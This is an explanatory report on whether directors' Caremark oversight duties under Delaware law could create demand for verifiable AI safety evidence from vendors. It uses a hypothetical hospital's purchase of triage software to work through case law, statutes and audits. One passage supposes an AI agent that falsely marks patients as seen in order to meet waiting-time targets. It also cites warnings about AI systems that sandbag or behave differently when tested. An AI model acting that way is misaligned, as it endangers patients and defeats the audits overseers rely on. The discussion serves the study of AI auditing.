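# Can directors' oversight duties create market demand for verifiable AI safety evidence?

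## How a director's legal duty could turn into a demand on an AI vendor

Under United States law, directors owe their company a duty to oversee its serious risks. The most influential version of this duty comes from Delaware, the legal home of roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, and is named after a 1996 case, *In re Caremark*. Under the Caremark duty, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, and must attend to what it reports. Lawyers have begun to apply the duty to artificial intelligence. Meson (2026), in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, argues that the decision to buy or build an AI system should go to the board, not only to the purchasing department.

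In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent checks on AI developers. They expect developers that pass rigorous outside audits to win customers, partly because a customer that relied on such an audit could later show that it had taken reasonable care. Together with the previous argument, this implies that directors who fear liability will make their companies ask AI sellers for proof of safety, and that sellers will compete to supply it.

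### A hospital group buys triage software

Suppose a for-profit Delaware hospital group, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, is about to buy AI software for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a national survey that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 and that 54% used it to support clinical decisions. In this example, the hospital group is the buyer, a company that purchases AI and uses it in its own business, and the software company is the vendor. If the vendor rents the underlying model from a larger AI developer, the hospital group is two contracts away from the people who trained the model.

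Shareholders elect the board of directors, a small group that meets several times a year, sets strategy and appoints the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the company day to day. The board will probably not pick the software. According to Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute at Duke University, the final purchase may rest with senior executives or the heads of individual business units. Ajay Gupta, vice chair of a regional hospital board who also runs a health care AI company, says in the American Hospital Association's *How Boards Should Engage in AI Decision-Making* that a board should stay out of the choice between two vendors but should know that management has thought the risk through. So the directors, whom shareholders are most likely to blame, are not the ones who read the vendor's documents. Delaware's courts have narrowed that gap since 2023 by holding that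 officers also owe an oversight duty within their own areas.

Suppose that for months the software wrongly rates some patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as able to wait, and several die. The families sue the hospital and perhaps the vendor, and the hospital or its malpractice insurer pays. The vendor may contribute little. Meson cites a market analysis in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability at the monthly subscription fee. The directors become personally involved only if a shareholder argues that the company lost money because the board failed to oversee it. The shareholder then brings a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Any money recovered goes to the company.

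Directors have strong defences. They owe the company fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who manage something for the benefit of others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide diligently, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors met these standards and do not second-guess their business decisions. *Governance of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020) recounts how Trans Union's experienced directors lost that presumption in 1985 because they had not informed themselves before recommending a merger. But carelessness is not enough for a Caremark claim, because Delaware courts place the Caremark duty under loyalty. A shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that directors knowingly neglected or acted against their duty. A board that heard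 a report on the triage software and chose badly is safe from that claim, but a board may be exposed if it never arranged to hear about patient safety, or if it read of the deaths and did nothing.

A Delaware company may excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. Even a director accused of disloyalty has some protection, since the company can promise to cover legal costs and usually buys directors' insurance, which pays its leaders' defence costs, settlements and judgments. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, a commentary in a Harvard law journal, advises companies to revise both the promise and the insurance for claims that arise from AI, which suggests that lawyers do not take these protections for granted.

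However, only 13% of the hospitals that Richwine and colleagues surveyed were for-profit, while 67% were non-profit and 20% belonged to governments. A non-profit hospital has no shareholders, so nobody can bring a shareholder suit on its behalf. Its directors still owe duties, but a state attorney general usually enforces them. Yet non-profit boards are acting on AI, which fear of shareholders cannot explain. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes how Intermountain Health, a non-profit with 33 hospitals, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee.

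### What could count as proof

Verifiable AI safety evidence is information about how an AI system behaves or is controlled that someone other than the vendor can check. A vendor's own statement qualifies only if the vendor also supplies a way to check it. Two documents from the triage market show what such statements look like. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the economics of a triage product called TriageGO, and three of its eight authors work at Danaher Diagnostics, on the vendor's side. *AI and triage redesign*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, reports how a New Jersey hospital system brought AI into its emergency department, and draws on a discussion that the company Mednition co-hosted. Both may be accurate, but a hospital director can't tell from the documents alone.

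An auditor's report on procedures comes from an independent firm that examines whether the vendor has the controls it describes. Lawyers and accountants call such a signed report an attestation. The best known in US software is SOC 2, which concerns a service provider's controls over security and related matters. A SOC 2 report on the triage software could confirm that only authorised staff can change the system and that the vendor logs complaints, even if the software overlooks sepsis.

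A repeatable test of behaviour addresses the sepsis question directly. Someone with no tie to the vendor runs the software on patients whose outcomes the hospital knows or will soon learn, scores the results and publishes the method so that others can repeat the test. Researchers have tested several prediction tools sold by Epic, the leading vendor of electronic health records in US hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. It measures the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not (0.5 is no better than chance, 1.0 is perfect). The model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 depending on the site, and it raised many false alarms. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic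 Clinical Decision Support* combines the outside tests of Epic's earlier tools and reports lower and more variable scores than the vendor's own figures, which is the practical reason to care who ran the test.

Outside tests of triage software are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found 14 studies. All used old records, and only five tested the model on outside data. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of adult patients and got a good AUC of 0.874, but cautions that an AUC does not show how the software performs at the cut-off a hospital uses. Its modelling, based on assumed cut-offs, projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits.

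All of these figures concern reliability, meaning whether the system does its task correctly. Alignment evidence concerns whether the system pursues aims that nobody intended, deceives people or works around the limits they set. That question hardly arises for a plain risk score. But the hospital might buy an AI agent that reads charts, orders tests and moves patients along the queue, and managers might judge it by waiting times. If the agent marks patients as seen when no one has seen them, the fault lies in what it is pursuing, not in its medical skill. Brundage and colleagues count both kinds of fault as unintended system behaviour, but the two need different tests. Patient records can show whether a risk score was right, but they are less useful for checking a system that behaves differently when it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors about systems that deliberately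 underperform in tests, which they call sandbagging. Directors might therefore create demand for reliability evidence and little or none for alignment evidence.

### The five links

For a director's duty to produce a useful demand on the vendor, five things have to hold.

1. The duty covers AI risk. A court ruling that let a claim proceed because a board had no means of hearing about an AI system central to the business would support this. So would a statute on AI safety, since Delaware courts take failures to obey positive law (the statutes and regulations that bind a company) more seriously than ordinary business risk. Rulings that treated AI failures as ordinary business risk would break the link. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that boards of companies that run on AI agents may stand where an ice cream maker's directors stood when they had no process for monitoring food safety.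 NACD's *Artificial Intelligence*, from an association of corporate directors, points to a dismissed suit over weak cybersecurity as a reason for doubt.

2. Directors feel exposed. The best support would be a difference in conduct between boards that face a real threat of suits and similar boards that do not. If insurance and the bad-faith standard leave directors unworried, or if they behave the same whatever the threat, the chain stops here.

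3. The company turns that exposure into demands on vendors. This step is easy to assume and hard to show, because the Caremark duty concerns reporting inside the company, and a board can meet it without asking a vendor for anything. Pierluigi Matera, a professor of corporate law, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI leaves the legal standard alone but changes how directors prove good faith, so that records of "careful vendor selection and supervision" may become central. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a law firm's advice to boards, recommends tailored checks, audits and contracts for outside AI. Contracts and questionnaires that ask for safety evidence, and that one can trace back to a board, would support the link. Boards that adopt policies while their staff sign the vendor's standard terms would break it. A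 buyer may also do the checking itself: in 2024, 70.7% of the hospitals in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that used machine learning evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models.

4. Vendors answer with evidence. Support would come from vendors that open their systems to outside testers because buyers asked. Vendors break the link if they refuse, or if they send a brochure and keep the customer. Bargaining power matters here. Three-quarters of the AI-using hospitals in Richwine and colleagues' survey got at least some of their AI from the company that supplies their health records, and a hospital will not lightly change its records system over a missing test report. The vendor may not hold the evidence either, if another company built the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model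 is fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too.

5. Buyers can use the evidence to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Unsafe systems would have to fail the test, and systems that passed would have to cause less harm in use. If every vendor passes, careful developers carry the cost of safety while careless ones make the same claims more cheaply, which is the market failure that Brundage and colleagues want audits to prevent. The Caremark duty gives directors little reason to insist on a discriminating test, because it asks for a good-faith effort. A weak certificate, sincerely relied on, might protect a director quite well.

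The links can also hold separately. A vendor may publish excellent tests for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's board.

### Other sources of the same demand

Regulation is the most obvious alternative source of this demand. The European Union's AI Act classifies emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Rules for high-risk AI apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. In California, the attorney general began writing to hospital chief executives in 2022 to ask which commercial decision tools they used, according to Duke-Margolis. Demand that comes from regulation should follow the dates and scope of the rules, regardless of who owns the hospital.

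A hospital that misses sepsis cases loses patients, pays settlements and damages its reputation, so a sensible manager would want proof that the software works even if no shareholder could ever sue. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, dropped the vendor of its AI note-taking tool when the vendor could not meet its requirements on patient data. The 25-member committee behind that decision has also rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. The requirements concerned data rather than the tool's behaviour, though, and the American Hospital Association's account does not link the decision to directors' liability.

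People affected by AI software can bring claims directly against its vendor, including under product liability, which makes sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an employment case that Meson describes, a federal court let job applicants proceed on the theory that the vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. A vendor that fears such claims has reason to test its product even if buyers don't ask it to.

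Insurers can also ask about AI. Meson reports that cyber insurers are adding such questions to their renewal forms, and Brundage and colleagues think insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. With directors' insurance, though, the insurer's questions may themselves result from directors' liability.

If directors' duties create demand for safety evidence, that demand should be stronger where shareholders can sue and should rise after rulings that widen the duty. Records should also show the board's involvement, such as a committee's request or a policy that purchasing staff cite. Comparing for-profit and non-profit hospitals that buy the same software could help test the effect of shareholder lawsuits, but the two groups differ in more than their exposure to lawsuits. For-profit hospitals were 8.5 percentage points less likely than local and state government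 hospitals to adopt machine learning in their records systems.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts establish what the duty could cover but offer little evidence of what directors do. Court records show how often suits advance. In a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman describes the $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers, which opened in July 2025, as perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company director to reach trial. Court records omit suits that nobody filed and the precautions that prevented them. Statistical studies can fill some of that gap by comparing firms that face a greater or lesser threat of suits. Of the three sources, these studies come closest to showing whether the threat changes what firms do, but most examine conduct other than buying AI.

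The histories of security and privacy show whether buyers in earlier markets came to demand proof from vendors, and what prompted them. Insurers' questions, prices and exclusions show which risks they take seriously enough to charge for. Company disclosures and contracts show whether the demand has been put in writing, but a contractual right to audit does not prove that any buyer has used it. Only tests of the audits and the models themselves can show whether the evidence distinguishes a triage system that catches sepsis from one that does not.

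## What the law requires of directors whose companies rely on AI

No Delaware court has settled whether the Caremark duty covers AI that a company buys. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no court there had decided a Caremark claim over AI risk. Lawyers who advise boards on AI therefore argue from older cases about kickbacks, money laundering, contaminated ice cream and a bad investment. The duty in those cases could extend to AI, but it demands less of directors than some advice on AI governance implies.

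### The Caremark test

Delaware's courts used to expect very little oversight from directors. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), shareholders sued directors whose employees had broken antitrust law. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. The Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, took a stricter view in *Caremark* (1996). Shareholders argued that Caremark International's directors should have known that employees were breaking a federal law against paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. In deciding whether to approve a settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors can't call themselves reasonably informed unless they have made sure the company has a system that gives them timely and accurate information. He added that they don't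 need detailed knowledge of everything the company does.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into the test that judges now apply. Directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set up a system and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. The court therefore placed the Caremark duty under loyalty, because a director who knowingly neglects a duty is not just careless but is failing to act for the company.

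*Stone* shows how much protection a modest compliance system gives directors. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions as money-laundering law required, and the bank paid a $50 million fine. Both sides agreed that weak internal controls had led to the fine. The directors still won, largely because of a report by the accounting firm KPMG that the shareholders had relied on in their complaint. KPMG described a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a compliance department of nineteen people, and a board committee that reviewed the programme each quarter. KPMG also found that parts of the programme complied poorly with the law, but the court took the report as proof that the board had tried.

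Two details of that report matter for AI. KPMG wrote it in 2004, after the government had begun to investigate, so the directors didn't need to have outside evidence when the violations happened. KPMG also examined the bank's own procedures, not its vendors' products.

Directors rarely admit that they didn't try, so judges infer bad faith from what the directors did and from the circumstances. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025) identifies which circumstances matter in each type of claim. When a board had no reporting system, judges ask how central the neglected risk was to the business. When a board had warnings, or red flags, they ask how clear the warnings were and how directly they pointed to the harm that followed. In what Shapira calls a business-plan claim, where directors approve a plan to profit by breaking the law, they ask how clear the legal obligation was and how widespread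 the violations were.

Under *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), whether a board without a reporting system has met its oversight duty depends on how central the risk is to the company. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had an outbreak of food contamination, and the lawsuit alleged that tests had found listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in its facilities since 2013. According to an account of the ruling on the legal site JD Supra, the board allegedly had no food safety committee and no set process for hearing about the subject. Managers reported on operations and chose whether to mention food safety. Another JD Supra article quotes the Supreme Court's view that the Caremark duty "would be a chimera" if such an arrangement were enough for a risk that is "essential and mission critical". The company had nominally followed federal food rules, but this didn't show that the board was monitoring anything.

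In *Marchand*, the court accepted that routine regulatory requirements usually stay below board level, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* points out. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes the ruling as giving more weight to an existing duty rather than making a major change. Shapira, writing six years later, thinks that courts did become more willing to scrutinise boards and to give shareholders access to internal documents. The direction since then is less clear. Oversight claims survived early challenges in the Teligent case, described in Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026), and in the eXp World Holdings case, covered by the law firm Stradley Ronon. However, *Duty of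 Oversight* (2026) reports an August decision that confirmed the high bar for such claims.

### Who can escape liability for carelessness

Allen defended this demanding test of liability in *Caremark* itself, arguing that it makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards while still prompting them to do the job in good faith. Delaware's legislature added further protection in section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which lets a company put a clause in its charter, its founding document, that waives damages for directors' carelessness in advance. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts that are not in good faith, knowing violations of law, or deals from which a director gained an improper personal benefit. The State of Delaware says on its corporate law website that the purpose is to encourage good-faith risk taking.

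Suppose a hospital group's directors approve triage software after a ten-minute presentation, without asking how it was tested. That may be gross negligence, which is carelessness serious enough to breach the duty of care. But if the group has a clause protecting directors from damages for such breaches, it cannot collect from them, even if the software harms many patients. It can collect only if the directors acted in bad faith or were otherwise disloyal, and a hurried decision usually does not meet that standard.

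Officers have less protection than directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery extended the oversight duty to them in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a case about sexual misconduct at the restaurant chain. The court started from the fact that boards depend on the people who run the company day to day for relevant and timely information. The Delaware law firm Morris James traces the extension to a 2009 Delaware Supreme Court ruling that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, and O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) describes it as a clarification rather than a break with precedent.

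The officers' oversight duty also falls under loyalty, so carelessness alone does not breach it. However, a shareholder can sue an officer for gross negligence, and section 102(b)(7) does not let a company excuse its officers from damages in a derivative suit. A chief medical officer who approved the triage software without reading the vendor's documents could therefore face a claim that the directors at the same meeting would escape. Officers are also more involved in the purchase, so they have a more direct reason than directors to ask a vendor for proof.

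Even so, the board can block most such suits against officers. It decides whether the company pursues a derivative claim, unless the shareholder can show that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. If a charter clause and the bad-faith standard protect the directors, the court will usually leave the decision with them, and the suit against the officers stops too.

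### Illegality and business risk

Delaware courts distinguish between a company that breaks the law and one that loses money on a lawful business risk. They reason that directors are supposed to take risks, and that judges who punished boards for failing to foresee losses would soon be reviewing ordinary business decisions. When Citigroup shareholders sued over the bank's losses, the Court of Chancery warned in 2009 that liability for failing to foresee them would "eviscerate the core protections of the business judgment rule".

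The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Marchner v. Riley*, decided in March 2026, is the most useful recent case for AI because the misconduct happened at another company. B. Riley Financial, an investment bank, helped take Franchise Group, a chain operator, private in 2023. It invested $216.5 million in equity and held a loan of about $201 million to a firm founded by Franchise Group's chief. Months later, a co-founder of Prophecy, an outside asset management firm, pleaded guilty to conspiracy over $294 million of losses hidden from investors. The scandal also involved Franchise Group's chief, who had ties to Prophecy. Franchise Group went bankrupt in 2024, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million. A shareholder argued that B. Riley's directors had ignored red flags.

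Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the case. The board had an active audit committee, outside auditors and outside lawyers, which was enough to defeat the claim that it had no reporting system. An auditor had found that management's review of investment valuations was weak, but a flaw in a reporting system doesn't show that the system was missing. The red-flags claim failed because the complaint mostly described what the directors "should have" known, while Delaware law requires actual knowledge. Falling projections and credit downgrades were signs of business risk, not illegality. When news of the fraud reached the board, it had two law firms investigate, one after the other.

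Another ground Will gave is central to vendor oversight. The duty concerns the company's internal compliance with positive law, and B. Riley's directors "had no duty to monitor the internal compliance of a separate company." In Will's view, the shareholder was really alleging careless research before an investment, and the charter excused carelessness. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* concludes that good process, rather than a perfect outcome, protects a board.

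B. Riley still faced a separate suit after the dismissal. In December 2025 a federal court had let some claims that the company and its founder misled investors go ahead. Directors and officers who worry about liability may therefore pay more attention to the company's statements to investors about its AI than to information from the vendor.

The Court of Chancery firmly separates illegality from business risk, but Shapira lists the exact position of the line among the unresolved questions in oversight law. The line is harder to draw when the issue is safety. Blue Bell's directors faced a claim over a product that made people ill and was subject to federal food safety rules. But a hospital that misses sepsis may have treated patients negligently without breaking any statute. A shareholder's lawyer would need to find a regulation on patient care that the hospital had violated, or persuade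 a court that patient safety is central enough to support a claim without one.

### Defects hidden in a vendor's model

If the triage vendor had faked its test results, that would be misconduct at a separate company under the reasoning in *Marchner*, and a hospital board that failed to discover it would have done no worse than B. Riley's directors did. *Stone* also supports this conclusion, because it repeats Allen's view that directors may assume the integrity of their own employees unless they have grounds to suspect deception, and it would be odd to expect them to be more suspicious of a vendor. The hospital's directors would be even less at fault if the vendor were honest and its model had a flaw nobody had noticed, because they can't consciously ignore a problem they don't know exists.

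The comparison with B. Riley is imperfect because B. Riley bought a stake in another business, while the hospital runs the vendor's software on its own patients. If the software leads the hospital to break a law that binds the hospital, the violation is the hospital's own, no matter who wrote the code. The separate-company argument then no longer applies, and only the knowledge requirement remains. A board that had set up no way to hear about patient safety could not use the vendor's secrecy as an excuse, because the board would have failed before any question about the vendor arose.

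Directors also have a legal reason to avoid seeking safety evidence. If the board obtains an independent test that shows the software missing sepsis, doing nothing could become bad faith. Without the test, the directors could more easily say that no warning reached them. Shapira argues that the duty to maintain a reporting system exists to counter this wish to remain ignorant. But the duty counters it strongly only for risks that are critical to the company. For the many AI tools that no court would call mission-critical, a cautious director who thought only about liability might prefer not to see detailed safety evidence.

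### Relying on experts

The best legal argument that directors should want vendor evidence comes from section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law. Directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information presented to the company by its officers, employees, board committees or any other person. When the information comes from an outsider, the directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence, and the company, or someone acting for it, must have selected that person with reasonable care.

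An independent laboratory that the hospital chose to test the triage software would easily fit this description. A vendor's own report might also fit, because the statute does not require the expert to be independent, and the vendor may well know its product better than anyone. An attestation fits less clearly because the vendor usually picks and pays the auditor, so it is hard to say that anyone selected the auditor on the hospital's behalf. The hospital could address this by having its own staff assess the auditor's qualifications and the scope of the report before the board relies on it.

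The board will rarely rely on the vendor directly. The hospital's chief medical officer will report that the software has been through the hospital's review, and the directors will rely on that officer, which the statute also protects. Even if the officer's review was only reading a brochure, the directors can still have relied on it in good faith. A record of reports to the board helps directors claim the section's protection, but the record need not contain anything an outsider could check.

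Section 141(e) also matters less in court than its wording suggests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) explains that the defense is seldom used because the business judgment rule, charter clauses limiting their liability, the company's promise to cover costs and insurance often protect directors first. It helps directors most in deals with a conflict of interest, or against claims of gross negligence where the charter has no such clause. It adds little against a Caremark claim, since a director who relied on an expert in good faith has by definition not acted in bad faith.

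The section applies by default to Delaware corporations without stock, a form that non-profits can use. A non-profit hospital organised this way can give its directors the same protection, even though it has no shareholders to sue them.

### How AI could change the proof of good faith

Pierluigi Matera's argument that AI changes the proof of good faith, but not the legal standard, depends on a particular use of AI. *Algorithmic Oversight* and the posts on the CLS Blue Sky Blog focus mainly on AI that companies use to monitor themselves, such as software that looks for fraud, sorts internal complaints or checks compliance. This software determines which problems people see, so if it misses a pattern of misconduct, no red flag reaches the board.

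Matera argues that a missing alert cannot prove bad faith, because a board can't ignore a signal that never appeared. Matera therefore looks for signs that the monitoring software itself is failing, such as declining accuracy, an unexplained drop in alerts, or reports of no problems while regulators open inquiries and employees complain. Directors who learn of such signs and do nothing could be consciously disregarding a red flag, even if they never learned of any specific wrongdoing.

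Matera argues that section 141(e) lets directors rely on vendors, but that the reliance must be informed and directors must reassess it from time to time. Directors could show this with records such as minutes of real discussion, regular performance reviews and documented validation that the system works for its purpose. Some of that material may have to come from the vendor, particularly where the buyer cannot see inside the model. Bongiorno and colleagues argue that opaque systems make it harder both to monitor AI internally and to diagnose an incident.

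Matera's claim is about what *may* become central to the evidence, and the cases so far only partly support it. The court decided *Marchner* on the existence of committees and advisers, despite the auditor's doubts about how well they worked. Matera also overstates *Stone*, writing that liability there depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal because the shareholders had shown no red flags. Under the existing cases, a board that documents a yearly review of its AI vendors would probably be safe, even if the review were thin.

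Matera is most concerned with AI systems that report to the board, whereas the triage software is used to treat patients. The argument would apply much more strongly if the hospital also used AI to sort incident reports and passed only the serious ones to its patient safety committee, because an error in the sorting could hide the deaths from the directors altogether.

Other common-law countries impose a broader duty on directors but may enforce it no more often. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares how the duty to act in the company's best interests applies to companies that adopt AI, including semi-autonomous agents, in legal systems such as the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and India. The duty applies to every board decision, so it covers AI adoption without any change in the law. But the paper calls it "rarely enforced" and finds that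 employees who lose their jobs to AI have very limited ability to use it. The paper argues that reputation and public expectations also shape what boards do. If so, a British or Canadian board that asks its AI vendors for evidence may be responding more to those pressures than to the threat of a lawsuit.

### AI statutes as a trigger

The Caremark duty is strongest where a company breaks positive law, so statutes largely determine how far the duty extends to AI. Those statutes need not mention AI. *Caremark* concerned payments for referrals, *Stone* concerned money laundering and *Marchand* concerned food. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) lists federal health and financial privacy laws among those that a company's AI use could breach. Those laws give a hospital's directors a reason to ask how a vendor handles patient data, but much less reason to ask how often its software misses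 sepsis.

AI-specific laws could fill that gap by making the lack of evidence itself a violation. Colorado's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of two American examples that Akin describes as they stood in March 2026. It sets obligations on risk management, documentation and impact assessment for certain high-risk systems used in important decisions about people. A company can't assess the impact of a system it knows nothing about, so such a requirement would lead buyers to ask their vendors questions.

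California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making that require notice to the people affected, a chance to opt out and, in some cases, a risk assessment. The rules apply where software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. They may not apply where a reviewer understands the output, weighs it independently alongside other information and has the authority to overrule it. A hospital could therefore avoid the rules without any evidence from the vendor by having a nurse make a real decision on each patient. Penalties are up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional.

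The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the hospital example. Its high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, and until then they can't support a claim that directors ignored a breach of them, though a board might reasonably prepare. A shareholder relying on a state law would likewise have to show that the provision bound the company on the date of the failure, and legislators can delay, narrow or repeal a provision before it takes effect. A federal law that overrode state AI rules would also remove them as a basis for such claims, though Congress could replace them with binding federal obligations.

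Akin argues instead that without clear AI regulation, directors can't feel wholly confident that they have done enough. Rules on audit committees and codes of ethics give directors a baseline, and a board that meets it can be fairly sure that a court won't find an utter failure of oversight. AI has no such baseline, so Akin advises directors to build company-wide oversight and screen suppliers for proper management of AI risk. This may well be sound business advice, but as a reading of the Caremark duty it overlooks that without an AI statute, the company also has no such law to break. Directors may therefore be harder to sue in an unregulated field, even if they feel less certain.

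### The board of the company that built the model

A company that develops AI models is closer to Blue Bell than a company that buys them. The model is its product, and a serious safety failure could threaten the whole business, so a court could plausibly treat safety as a mission-critical risk for its board. The limit in *Marchner* would not help its directors much, because the testing, the warnings from staff and the decision to release a model all take place inside the company.

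Directors of a developer with no process for hearing about safety tests would therefore be in a weaker position than a hospital board that had never discussed its triage vendor. A developer's board could also face the business-plan claim that Shapira describes if it approved a model's release knowing that this would break a clear legal requirement. Both claims are easier to bring where a safety statute binds the developer. Without one, the directors could answer that releasing an imperfect model was a business risk, and the court would have to decide how far the reasoning about food safety extends to software.

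This exposure could help buyers indirectly. If directors insist on regular safety reports, the developer will produce evidence that might not otherwise exist, and evidence that already exists is cheaper to share. Tests at the developer could also make an audit of the triage software more credible, as Brundage and colleagues' point about underlying models implies. However, the directors owe their duty to the developer, not to its customers, and can satisfy it with confidential reports. A board worried about lawsuits may have good reason to keep those reports from buyers.

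The triage vendor rents its model from the developer, but patient safety is as central to its business as it is to the hospital's, so its own directors could owe a duty to monitor how the software performs. The practical threat of a lawsuit depends on who owns the vendor. A start-up whose founders and a few investors hold all the shares has fewer people with a reason to sue than a listed company.

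### What the hospital's board has to do

For the hospital group, the mission-critical risk is patient safety, not AI as such. The directors have to make a good-faith effort to hear about serious harm to patients, whatever its cause. A patient safety committee that meets regularly and a rule that managers must report certain events would do much to meet this duty. The rule matters because Blue Bell's managers could choose what to tell the board. If the hospital's managers can treat deaths linked to the triage software as an IT problem and leave them out of their reports, the board's system has the same weakness. The cases don't require a separate AI committee or a director with technical training.

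The directors must also respond once a warning reaches them. If the committee reads that several patients with sepsis waited for hours after the software rated them low priority, it can't simply move to the next item. The response must be genuine, but it may be slow or turn out to be wrong, since courts do not second-guess its quality. The directors also may not knowingly let the hospital break the law, for example by keeping the software running after they learn that a regulation forbids its use.

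Much of what advisers recommend goes beyond this, including an independent test before purchase, a contractual right to audit the vendor and a yearly check against the hospital's own patient records. These are sensible measures that could prevent deaths, reduce malpractice payments and give the directors better evidence of good faith if someone sues. But the directors would probably satisfy the Caremark duty without any of them, as long as the hospital's patient safety committee met and read its reports. The officer who bought the software would have more to fear from a claim of gross negligence.

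In some situations, the duty comes close to requiring evidence from the vendor. A statute might require the hospital to obtain it, and the board would then have to treat a missing report like any other breach of an important law. The hospital might use a vendor's AI to select which incidents the board hears about, and the directors could not vouch for their own reporting system without knowing how well that software works. Or the deaths might already have happened, and only the vendor could explain them. The directors' obvious response would then be to ask the vendor for its test records, but they could also meet their duty by switching the software off.

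## What courts have done when directors were sued for failed oversight

Delaware courts have almost never held a director liable on a Caremark claim, although shareholders now bring such claims often. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) analysed every Delaware Caremark decision since the doctrine began and concluded that it has less effect than its reputation suggests. Shiman argues that boards changed their practices because the law seemed to have become stricter, but that courts rarely hold directors liable.

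Shapira gives the doctrine more weight, calling it one of the most important in corporate law and noting that an oversight suit now follows "virtually every corporate fiasco". The two accounts are compatible because suits have become common but judgments against directors have stayed rare. After a shareholder files, the directors ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they could amount to a breach. If the claim survives, the shareholder's lawyers can demand internal emails and question directors under oath, and the defendants usually settle.

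If Shiman is right, directors may ask for more safety evidence than the law requires because they overestimate the danger. But court decisions can't show how boards behave, so that part of the thesis needs other support.

### How many claims survive

Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers, reported that virtually no Caremark claim survived a motion to dismiss before 2019, and that a handful have since. The change followed the Delaware Supreme Court's June 2019 ruling on the ice cream maker Blue Bell. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, 2022) found that four of the next nine opinions on such claims let the case continue.

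Four out of nine overstates a director's risk because the nine opinions leave out the disasters over which nobody sued. Nine opinions are also too few to give a reliable rate. Shareholders' lawyers usually ask for a company's records before they file, and *Duty of Oversight*, an August 2026 commentary on a Boeing case, notes that good board records may persuade them not to sue. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, courts also kept the standard high that year, stressing that generally only extreme circumstances support a finding of bad faith.

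All the claims in the table survived a motion to dismiss, at least for a time. The details come from Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) and *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (McCormick, 2025), the Delaware chancellor's ruling on the drug maker Teligent.

| Company | Main allegation | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell (ice cream) | The board had no system for hearing about food safety | Full trial in 2026 |
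| Clovis Oncology (drugs) | Directors ignored detailed reports about a drug trial | Claim went forward in 2019 |
| Boeing (aircraft) | Directors ignored a fatal crash as a warning | Settled for $237.5 million |
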